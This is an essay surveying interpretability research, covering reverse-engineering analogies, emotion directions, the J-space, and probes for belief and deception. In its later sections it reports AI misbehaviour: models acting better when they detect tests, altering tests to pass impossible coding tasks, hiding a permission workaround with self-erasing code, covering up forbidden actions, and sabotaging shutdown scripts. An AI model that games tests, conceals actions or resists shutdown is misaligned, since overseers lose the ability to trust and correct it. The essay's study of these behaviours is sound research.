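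Their evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things in all three trials. It counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals, also in all three trials. Kumar and colleagues conclude that it used different algorithms for the two questions. But a single unreliable algorithm that is sensitive to wording could make the same mistake, and outputs alone do not show which explanation is right.

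Still, the skulls show that two networks with the same architecture and almost the same outputs can differ greatly in how well they divide into parts. A researcher therefore has to check whether a particular network divides well, because its success at its task doesn't establish that. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in recent language models have one main function, those models may divide more cleanly than the trained skull network, but several of their neurons could still have the same function.

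### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a system that meets all the conditions so far, with complete access, a known function and well-separated parts. The system was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and recovered all 3,510 transistors and their connections, accurately enough to simulate the chip running old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and analysed it with popular methods from neuroscience.

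In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any of the rest stopped only one or two. These transistors perform simple operations such as addition, which are not specific to any game, although the usual reasoning would suggest that some of them might be "Donkey Kong transistors". Knowing which games need a transistor is little help in working out what it does, and the pattern would probably be different for a fourth game.

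Other methods were misleading in similar ways. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip physically has only one. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although their function was not directly related to it.

An electrical engineer would say the chip repeats a cycle. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends the contents of some registers (small stores of numbers) to a unit that does arithmetic, and saves the result. That unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, which are built from transistors. The methods found real patterns in the data but did not produce this description.

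The study shows that complete access and a tidy design are not enough for reverse engineering. The investigator also needs suitable methods and concepts, such as "register" and "adder". The study does not show that reverse engineering is impossible, since students of computer architecture learn exactly how such chips work. People who reverse engineer a binary already know what compilers tend to produce, such as loops and function calls, and look for those. Interpretability researchers have no such catalogue of what gradient descent produces, so they are assembling one as they go, with entries such as name movers and induction heads.

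Experiments on trained networks have some advantages over the experiments on the chip. Jonas and Kording note that disabling transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation instead of running a whole game. Wang and colleagues did something close to this by using sentences from fixed templates that all posed the same small problem. They also swapped activations between chosen inputs instead of only disabling components.

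### Copying porcelain and copying a computer

The phrase "reverse engineering" covers more than one task. In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij contrast copying a substance with copying a computer. Their example of a substance is porcelain, which Europe was importing from China in large quantities by the sixteenth century. Europeans did not know how to make it, and experimented with materials including glass, soapstone and animal bones. Potters in Florence produced a soft version in about 1575, and the alchemist Johann Böttger made true porcelain in Saxony in 1708.

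Guest and colleagues describe this as a search. The search starts with a set of possible ingredients $I$, a set of possible methods, and a target $T$, which is the set of properties the product must have. The task is to find some of the ingredients, $I'\subseteq I$, and a method $m$ such that $m(I')$ has every relevant property in $T$. The search succeeds if the copy resembles the original closely enough.

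Their example of copying a computer is IBM's System/360, which was reverse engineered in the Soviet Union and elsewhere in the Eastern Bloc. Such a copy must carry out the same computations as the original. Machines with different parts can do this, so the parts don't have to closely resemble the original's, and close resemblance wouldn't be enough on its own.

Guest and colleagues criticise cognitive scientists who say that the mind is a computer but then treat it as a substance, for instance by taking a correlation between brain activity and a network's activations as a sign that the two work alike. Their distinction between computers and substances is also useful for interpreting networks. Mutlu compared image networks by testing for resemblance, as a porcelain maker would, whereas causal abstraction tests for the same computation, as someone copying a computer would.

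They also hold that neither kind of reverse engineering can make sense of something that nobody engineered. The term originally meant extracting know-how from an object that people made. People put know-how into a network's architecture and training, but nobody ever had the know-how in its weights, so there are no lost design documents for researchers to reconstruct.

### What a designer would have done

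Comparing networks to engineered machines can also lead researchers to assume that every part of a network has a purpose, because engineers include parts for a reason. Class-selective neurons seem to be an exception. These neurons, which are often found in image networks, respond mainly to one class of object, such as dogs. Earlier studies had found that removing them from a finished network does little harm. *The Special Role of Class-Selective Neurons in Early Training* (Ranadive et al., 2023) reports that many of them appear in the first few rounds of training and then become rarer. Preventing them from forming early on damaged the final network, but suppressing them later had little effect on accuracy. The ones that remain seem to be left over from early training, and a researcher who examined only the finished network might have wrongly attributed a purpose to them.

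Engineers also like to give each part one job, but that job can serve many purposes. In a microprocessor running a video game, the same adder can update the score and move a character across the screen. Similarly, a neuron or attention head can perform one operation that many behaviours depend on, so a label based on a single behaviour may be too narrow. A neuron or head may also perform several unrelated operations, since ordinary training objectives don't prevent this.

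Finally, a trained network can contain duplicate parts that an engineer would have left out, and researchers who think of it as an engineered machine may not expect them. Training often adds a small penalty on large weights, called weight decay, but otherwise puts little pressure on a network to remove duplicates. Zhong and colleagues found networks that ran several imperfect pizza algorithms side by side, and GPT-2 small has backup heads for its name movers. When several circuits fit the evidence equally well, researchers who prefer the smallest are assuming that training avoids redundancy as an engineer would.

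### Studying how structure arises

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, calls this habit "interpretability creationism" in a 2023 essay of that name, because it explains a trained model as if someone had made it in its final form. Saphra compares it to an old European belief that small birds raise cuckoo chicks out of hospitality. The behaviour makes more sense once we know that cuckoos evolved as parasites. Saphra argues that researchers should likewise look at how a structure arose during training before deciding what it is for.

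Angelica Chen, Saphra and colleagues (2023) studied how BERT changes during training in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, for example by attending from a verb to its object. These heads appeared abruptly, as the loss fell steeply, and the model's performance on grammar tests improved soon afterwards. To test whether the heads caused this improvement, the researchers trained models with a penalty that discouraged this kind of attention, and those models failed to develop normal grammatical abilities. But applying the penalty only briefly, early in training, improved the final model, apparently because the grammatical heads had been competing with other useful strategies. Examining the finished weights would not have revealed this competition.

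Watching a network train can also show that gradual internal changes preceded a sudden change in behaviour. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97. The model learned its training examples in fewer than 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on new examples stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99% only after about 79,000. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. The regular patterns in the neurons and attention that accompanied the final solution were already faintly and partly visible much earlier, as Nanda and colleagues had found for modular addition.

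The history of training might help show where one circuit ends and another begins. CarolusRenniusVitellius outlines a way to define a circuit by looking for things that training selects together, but describes the attempt as incomplete. Studying this history requires copies of the model from many stages of training, which few companies publish. Knowing how a structure arose also does not establish what it does now, so researchers still have to intervene on the finished network.

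### Biology without a designer

The lack of a designer for a network's algorithm is less of a problem if researchers treat the network more like an organism than a machine. Biologists have explained a great deal about how the heart and the synapse work, although nobody designed those either. Kästner and Crook recommend that interpretability researchers adopt the life sciences' strategies for discovering mechanisms. Biologists combine strategies such as taking a system apart, locating a function, and working out how the parts are organised. They revise their division into parts when the results do not fit.

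This reply drops the analogy with compiled programs but keeps the goal of explaining a network by its mechanisms. It also lowers expectations, because biological explanations usually cover one function at a time, allow for exceptions and accumulate over decades. Researchers who work this way can hope to explain particular behaviours of a network, but have less reason to expect to recover the equivalent of complete source code.

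### Training networks to be legible

Another response is to train networks to have structure that people can follow, rather than rely on the structure ordinary training produces. Anthropic tried this in 2022 by changing the neurons' activation function to a softmax linear unit. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, this increased the share of neurons that seem to correspond to concepts people understand. The researchers warned that the change might make some features easier to see by hiding others.

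In *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then looked for the circuits behind simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In one model, one neuron detects any quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

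However, Gao and colleagues estimated that their models needed 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of similar ability. They also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than leading models have.

Sheppard and colleagues encourage regular structure without deleting weights. They train a second network, called a unified factored organizer, to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations. They train the main network both to do its task and to make its activations easy to reconstruct. When they used this method to draw a butterfly from Picbreeder, the output was almost the same as after ordinary training, but the patterns in the hidden neurons matched the butterfly's symmetry much better. Gradient descent can therefore produce less disorderly representations than those Kumar and colleagues found.

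The method also sped up learning. With weight decay, the fastest version reached 99% accuracy on new division problems in about a twelfth as many training steps as weight decay alone. Without weight decay, it could cut the number of steps by more than a factor of 100. These figures count only the transformer's training steps. The tests used small networks, and activations that are easy for another network to compress may still be hard for a person to explain.

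Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, wants to use what researchers find inside a model during training to influence what it learns, a broader aim it calls "intentional design". A model trained to score well on an interpretability method may learn to do so without becoming easier to understand, just as softmax linear units may have hidden some features. Researchers can reduce this risk by also testing the model with methods that weren't used in training.

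All these approaches strengthen the machine argument for future networks. They strengthen it less for existing ones, because an explanation of a sparse network may not apply to an ordinary network that gives the same outputs. Gao and colleagues reported only preliminary results from using sparse models to explain ordinary ones.

### Two teams change their priorities

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its interpretability team, which includes Nanda, had moved away from trying to fully reverse engineer networks. The team now focuses on problems it considers important for making artificial general intelligence go well, and measures progress on tasks with a clear test of success, such as finding a goal that someone has hidden in a model.

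The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse engineering, including its own, and listed several obstacles. Dictionaries of features still reconstruct activations with substantial errors that show no sign of going away. Self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret, and features may overlap across layers as well as within them. Models also increasingly act as agents that produce long chains of reasoning and use tools, so an answer depends on much more than a single run of the network. The team saw no sign that inherently interpretable models would become cheap enough to compete with leading ones.

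The team's experience with sparse autoencoders shows why it wanted clearer tests. It spent much of 2024 on them, and some new designs had smaller reconstruction errors, but nobody knew how small an error would be small enough. The team learned more from testing specific predictions. For example, it expected a classifier built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. The team still finds autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

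The Google DeepMind team also gave an example of how much researchers can do with partial understanding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They obtained the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The Google DeepMind team acknowledges that such a result needs careful checking, since the intervention might have affected behaviour in other ways.

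A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team reported a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by dividing them into interpretable components. Over the past year it had turned to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction. One reason was that models' written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what they do. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors may need to read activations as well. Another reason was that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what had happened inside the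 models at the time.

Both teams were deciding how to use their time, and neither claimed to have shown that complete reverse engineering is impossible. Google DeepMind describes its choice as one bet among several and explicitly does not ask others to stop. Some of its reasons bear on the machine argument, since self-repair and persistent reconstruction errors are evidence that networks are hard to divide into separate parts. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency and would apply even if networks were easy to divide.

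## Reading human capacities into a network

Investigators who want to know what happened inside Claude during a cyberattack will be tempted to use words such as "planned", "panicked" and "intended", which people developed to describe one another. Applying these words to a network may describe its behaviour correctly and still introduce assumptions that nobody has checked. Comparing the network to a machine carries a similar risk, because it may lead someone to assume that every part has a purpose.

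This kind of wording has become more common. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, used a language model to find sentences in research abstracts where "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" as a replacement for terms like "the model". In a large archive of language-processing research, the share of abstracts with at least one such sentence rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. Interpretability was among the topics with the highest shares. The method detects only phrasing, so it doesn't show how many researchers meant it literally.

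### Two opposite errors

Psychologists distinguish what someone can do from what they do on a particular occasion. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how well a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because of panic.

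Anthropomorphism is ascribing human capacities to a system without sufficient evidence, often because its performance looks human. The classic example is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple rules to turn people's statements into questions. Some users felt it understood them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares this to seeing faces in clouds, and suggests that people may respond this way even when they know they are talking to a program.

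Anthropocentric bias means denying that a system has a capacity because it does not exercise that capacity in a human way or under human test conditions. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are heavy". But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had seen only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

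A model can also fail because it has too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that can repeat part of its calculation as often as an experimenter allows. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because "the ___ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

Someone could use such explanations to excuse any failure, so each explanation needs its own test. For example, models that solved letter-sequence puzzles did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Some took this as evidence that the models could not reason by analogy, and others replied that the scrambled version required counting, which the models did badly. If counting is the obstacle, performance should recover when the models can use a program that counts.

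A model may succeed at a task by a method that people don't use. Millière and Rathkopf call denying its competence for that reason alone "mechanistic chauvinism". Claude 3.5 Haiku's two-path method of addition differs from the one taught in schools, but whether the model can add depends on how well its method works for new numbers, which a table of memorised sums couldn't handle.

### Morgan's canon and McDermott's warning

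People who study animals faced this problem long before computer scientists did. In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it. Morgan's terrier could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had seen it find the trick by accident and improve slowly through repetition, but a visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that the dog understood latches.

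The canon guards against anthropomorphism but not against anthropocentric bias. The philosopher Cameron Buckner objects that researchers apply such scepticism to animals and machines while comparing them with an idealised picture of people. Buckner calls this mistake anthropofabulation. People also rely on shortcuts, and their answers also depend on wording. Buckner prefers David Hume's principle that an explanation of a mental ability shared by people and animals should apply to both. Millière and Rathkopf likewise want evidence to decide each case, and quote the philosopher Elliott Sober's remark that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

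In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers anthropomorphized their own programs by giving parts of them names like "UNDERSTAND" and then treating the names as evidence of those abilities. He suggested that they call such a part "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Interpretability researchers can apply the same test by renaming a "deception feature" to "feature 4071", so that they have to support the original label with evidence of what the feature does.

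### Planning a rhyme

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model's next line ended in "rabbit". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they report that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the second line with "habit", and when they added a feature for "green", it ended the line with "green".

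They called this planning. Their measurements showed that the model represented a possible last word several words early, and that changing this representation changed the line. A model can also carry information about later words just because it happens to help predict the next word. That explanation is unlikely here, since "rabbit" is little help in predicting "His", the first word of the second line.

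If the model is planning, its target should also affect the words that lead up to it. Neel Nanda discusses evidence for this in a contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses to a later Anthropic paper. In an experiment from that paper, patching could switch the end of a poem between "the morning light" and "the coming fight". The word before the rhyme changed to suit it, which suggests that the model used the target to choose the preceding word.

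This is planning in a limited sense. A person planning a poem may also compare several endings, stick to one despite distractions and abandon it if the line isn't working, and these experiments cover only a single line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that another model, Gemma 2 2B, improvised on the same rhyming task instead of planning.

### Emotion vectors

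In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported finding directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations for 171 emotion words. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, explains that the team derived each direction from stories the model wrote to depict that emotion. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) used a similar method for eight emotions, starting from text that people had labelled. Each of its directions points from the average activation for the other emotions towards the average for the emotion it represents.

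The directions in Claude were arranged roughly as psychologists arrange human emotions, by pleasantness and intensity. They also affected what Claude did. When it had to write code that could not work, it sometimes altered the tests to pass them, and the "desperate" direction was more active in such cases. Adding that direction made Claude cheat in situations where it usually didn't.

Anthropic calls these states "functional emotions" and does not say that Claude feels them. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust compares this use of "emotion" to saying that a laptop has memory, which nobody takes to mean that the laptop experiences remembering. Rust thinks a different word would prevent confusion but admits that a better one is hard to find.

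The word "emotion" may be wrong even in the functional sense. Peiris suggests that the model might instead represent situations, such as having few options left or being observed. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a method that starts from emotion words would find directions that partly match the model's representations of them. Steering would work wherever the match was close, but an emotion probe would miss any aspect of the situation that has no corresponding emotion.

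Some results are hard to reconcile with the emotional interpretation. Adding the "desperate" direction made Claude cheat more, but its text showed no sign of desperation. Subtracting the "calm" direction also increased cheating, but with outbursts in capital letters. In a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, directions for pleasant emotions made destructive actions more common, while directions for unpleasant emotions made them rarer. The "paranoia" and "perfectionist" directions had similar effects in that model, although perfectionism is a personality trait rather than an emotion.

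Peiris's other arguments are less convincing. When Mythos Preview tried and failed to prove an unprovable statement, the "desperate" direction became more active. Its activity fell when the model settled on a trivial trick, and directions for hope and satisfaction became more active as the model presented a false proof. Peiris finds satisfaction odd when nothing has been achieved, but people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong. The same human emotion can also lead to caution in one setting and recklessness in another, so the mixed effects on misbehaviour do not rule out emotions. Finally, "an agent with narrowing options" is close to a definition of desperation. If an emotion is any state that tracks such a situation and shapes the response to it, the two hypotheses partly overlap.

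They do make different predictions about concealment. Mythos Preview once hid a way around its permissions by using code that erased itself. Anthropic's published analysis of this episode used sparse autoencoder features and verbal descriptions of activations, but did not report activity along the emotion directions. Peiris proposes measuring it. If it did not change while features for concealment were active, a monitor that tracked only those directions would have missed the behaviour. In cases of cheating on tests, if features for cheating became active before activity along the "desperate" direction rose, desperation would be an unlikely cause.

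A geometric comparison would take even less work. In Mythos Preview, a feature for unsafe code had a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with the emotion directions closest to it, so any one of those directions accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length (0.13² ≈ 0.017). All 171 emotion directions together could account for much more. Nobody has published the same figures for the concealment features.

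Steering can also produce text quite unlike the emotion it is supposed to induce. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) moved a model's activations along an axis from joy to anger. Three raters who did not know which texts were which agreed that the tone had shifted as intended. Text steered towards joy stayed fluent, but text steered towards anger became garbled profanity, whereas angry people can usually still finish a sentence.

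### The J-space and conscious access

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in a position to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the activation $h$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would alter the final vector at that position or a later one, $t'$. They averaged this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

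$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into token scores gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction, and only a few are strongly active at once. The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding a few of these directions together. It accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer.

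Gurnee and colleagues chose these directions only for their link to speech, then found that the model also used them to reason. While the model was reading a Spanish passage, they replaced the "Spanish" direction with "French". When questioned, the model said the passage was in French and gave "Franc" instead of "Peseta" as the currency used before the euro. Yet it kept writing in Spanish when it continued the passage. Removing the most active J-space directions left most basic abilities intact but impaired tasks that required several steps of internal reasoning.

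Gurnee and colleagues compare this to access consciousness, Ned Block's term for information being available for reasoning, action and report. According to global workspace theory, information in the brain becomes available in this way when it enters a shared space that many specialised processes can read from. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude experiences anything, and Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) points out that they have not shown that it does.

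The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see close parallels and suggested further tests. In one, the last word of a sequence depends on the first, with unrelated words in between. People seem to need conscious access to bridge a time gap like this. In preliminary results, removing J-space directions made Claude worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent. In another test, the model had to avoid naming a country that a passage implied. Removing the country's direction from early J-space layers made it fail about five times as often, although it could still name the country when asked.

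Dehaene and Naccache also list differences. The brain sustains information in its workspace through loops, whereas a transformer passes it forward once per token. The J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts, compared with three or four items in human working memory, though later analysis grouped the concepts into about six coherent ideas. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that Claude has the separate specialised processors the theory describes.

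In their commentary, Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study the possible moral status of AI systems, find strong evidence that some of the model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. A workspace as the theory defines it would also need specialised modules that all receive the same information. The wide influence of J-space directions is weak evidence of such sharing, because the researchers chose those directions for their influence on later words.

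Whether access would also mean experience is a separate dispute. Dehaene and Naccache think consciousness is nothing more than information entering the workspace. Others think experience requires something more, perhaps a living body. More measurements of Claude's activations would not settle the dispute. Nanda, who reproduced the core results on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B, declines to judge the comparison with the workspace and uses the term "working memory" for where the model holds intermediate results.

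### Belief, desire and intention

In everyday life, people explain behaviour by referring to beliefs, desires and intentions. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) examine attempts to find such states inside language models. Researchers first list the conditions for a state such as belief, then look for an internal representation that meets them.

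Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions for counting a representation as a belief. It should usually be true where we would expect the system to have true beliefs, fit with the system's other representations, work across different subjects, and guide what the system does. Researchers have therefore looked for a "truth direction" that separates true statements from false ones. An early probe trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, such as "Paris is not in France".

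Lennart Bürger and colleagues explain this with two directions. In a simplified version, let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is

$$h=\tau g+\tau p\,q$$

where $g$ is a general truth direction and $q$, at right angles to it, reverses its meaning under negation. On affirmative statements $h=\tau(g+q)$, so a probe will learn the direction $g+q$. On negated statements $h=\tau(g-q)$, and the probe's score is

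$$(g+q)\cdot\tau(g-q)=\tau\big(\lVert g\rVert^2-\lVert q\rVert^2\big)$$

If $g$ and $q$ have equal lengths, the score for every negated statement is zero, so the probe cannot tell true ones from false ones. If $q$ is longer, the probe misclassifies every negated statement. Training on both affirmative and negated statements lets a probe find $g$.

Friedman and Duede argue that even a good truth probe could not distinguish belief from acceptance. A lawyer may accept, for the purposes of a trial, that her client is innocent without believing it. Both states can guide her actions, stay consistent with her other commitments and apply to many subjects. But belief responds to evidence and stays the same across settings, whereas acceptance depends on practical stakes. A probe trained on sentences labelled true or false has no examples of this difference.

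An experiment could ask a model to decide whether a bridge is safe, varying both the quality of the inspection report and what will cross, a bicycle or a loaded lorry. A representation of belief should change with the report and stay the same when only the traffic changes. The experimenter could still read that representation with a probe, so Friedman and Duede's objection counts more against probing in a single setting than against examining a model's internals.

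Desire is harder to define. Some philosophers require only a state that represents an outcome and disposes the system to bring it about. Others add tendencies to take pleasure in the outcome, to attend to news about it and to judge it good, and they count a system as having desires if it shows enough of these tendencies. A language model could meet the first definition while lacking most of the tendencies in the second.

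Iwan Williams has made the most detailed case about intention, though only a partial one. Williams considers two kinds of representation, function vectors and output features. A function vector is an average of attention-head outputs that makes a model perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, without examples in the prompt. Output features, like the one for "rabbit", directly raise the scores of particular tokens.

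| Condition for intention | What Williams finds |
|---|---|
| It works to make the world match its content | Plausibly met |
| It can concern later outcomes | Met for at least ten tokens ahead |
| Its content can be abstract | Met |
| It involves commitment | Doubtful, because rejected options still affect the output |
| It fits into a wider system of plans | Partly met, because the representations constrain one another only loosely |

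Williams concludes that if these are intentions, they are not so in the human sense. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a plan B in mind, and that it influences how they carry out plan A. A word that the model didn't choose might affect the line for the same reason. Their reply shows that the evidence is ambiguous, but not that the model has fallback plans. A fallback should have more influence when the first plan is at risk. An experimenter could test this by making the chosen rhyme harder to reach.

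Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein are more optimistic about studying a model's internals. They argue that language models have internal representations according to several leading theories of representation. They concede that there is less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but think that "perfect internal access" makes up for much of the difference. The microprocessor study showed, however, that complete access does not guarantee understanding. Goldstein and Levinstein also find the evidence unclear on whether the representations that track truth guide what models do.

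Friedman and Duede want researchers to start from behaviour by varying a model's training and instructions, the type of prompt, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it can see. In one of their examples, Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics, then watched which utensils the models selected with a tool. After the models debated or read about the subject, both their answers and their choices often shifted. People who deploy models can use this finding without deciding whether the models believe anything.

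A model may behave better when it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the J-space during some safety evaluations. Even tests in many settings would miss misbehaviour if the model recognised every test, so researchers also need internal evidence.

### Evidence for human-like misbehaviour

Mental words matter most in research on deception, scheming and self-preservation, because companies and governments may act on the results. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of these studies need stronger evidence for what they claim. They separate three kinds of claim:

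- **Behavioural:** a model produces a certain behaviour at a certain rate under stated conditions.
- **Functional:** the behaviour reliably has some effect, such as misleading people.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** a particular cause, inside or outside the model, produces the behaviour.

A study can support the last kind of claim without supporting the one before it, so researchers need not establish each kind in order. But Gupta, Nutter and colleagues hold that anyone who writes about a model's intentions needs causal evidence. As an example to follow, they cite a study in which researchers found a direction for refusing harmful requests, removed it, saw refusals disappear and checked that other abilities survived. That experiment shows what controls refusal, but deciding whether the model intends to refuse would still require criteria like Williams's.

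Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probes were tested on responses that contained falsehoods but no deceit, and often classified them as deceptive. In some of these responses, the model was following a user's request for sarcasm or "wrong answers only". In others, it played a medieval peasant or translated a deceptive line for someone else. The probes seem to respond partly to falsehood or to the style of deceptive text.

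Measurements of behaviour can be fragile too. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions, a result known as emergent misalignment. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues rescored one set of answers from experiments of this kind and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the AI judge and the threshold. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A small misalignment rate after harmful training may therefore be partly a side effect that any unusual training would produce.

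*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares studies of AI scheming with the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes to sign. Washoe, a chimpanzee, signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. Some people thought she had invented a name for swans, but she may just have signed about the water and then about the bird. When Herbert Terrace's team studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, they found that many of his signs copied what his teachers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues think studies of AI scheming rely on anecdotes and mental language in the same way. Controlled tests are easier to run on language models, since an experimenter can rerun the same scene thousands of times with one detail changed.

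Some models sabotaged a script that was supposed to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that much of this behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues accept that early warnings can justify monitoring before anyone knows the cause, but they object to presenting them as settled findings about a model's goals.

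### Why mental words might work

A language model learns from text by and about people. Representing that a character is frightened helps the model predict what the character will do next. Peiris reports that Claude's emotion directions came from this early training on human text, and that the same direction responds to the situation of a fictional character, a user or the model itself. Human psychology could become part of how a model works this way, even though the model has no body and had no childhood.

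Researchers at Anthropic build on this idea in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), proposing that a model first learns to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. People can then predict much of the model's behaviour by asking what such a character would do. The J-space results fit this proposal. After the later training, but not before, the Assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, appeared in the J-space while the model was still reading the user's message.

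Betley and colleagues ran a better test of the idea. They trained another copy of GPT-4o on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that users said they needed it for a computer security class. That copy gave almost no misaligned answers to unrelated questions, whereas the original gave them about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. Describing the training as "more insecure code" does not predict this difference. A character who secretly harms users would probably be hostile in other conversations, while one who helps a teacher would not. The control also makes it unlikely that unusual code alone caused the effect, although the two sets of requests differed in wording.

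Anthropic defends emotional vocabulary on similar grounds. According to The Decoder, the company acknowledges a taboo against anthropomorphism but says that "desperate" refers to a "specific, measurable pattern of neural activity". This only partly answers McDermott's complaint, because a measurable pattern shows that the label refers to something but not that it is the right label, which is what Peiris questions. Ibrahim and Cheng also grant that thinking of models as people has led to useful methods, such as asking a model to reason step by step, but they want researchers to pursue other approaches as well.

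### Predictions that only the mental term makes

Researchers can test a mental term by comparing it with a plain description of the same mechanism. They write down what each predicts about experiments that nobody has run, then run the ones where the predictions differ. If the plain description predicts the results just as well, the mental term adds only its connotations.

Adding the "desperate" direction makes Claude cheat more on impossible tasks. If the direction works like desperation, adding it should also make Claude take worse risks in unrelated tasks, and its activity should fall when someone tells Claude that failure is acceptable. If it tracks a lack of options, that reassurance should make little difference, but offering another legitimate way to finish should lower its activity.

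Gurnee and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the J-space. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change what it does when uninterrupted. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in the same situations without the interruption, although it had not been directly trained on them. After training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space, and removing those representations largely undid the improvement.

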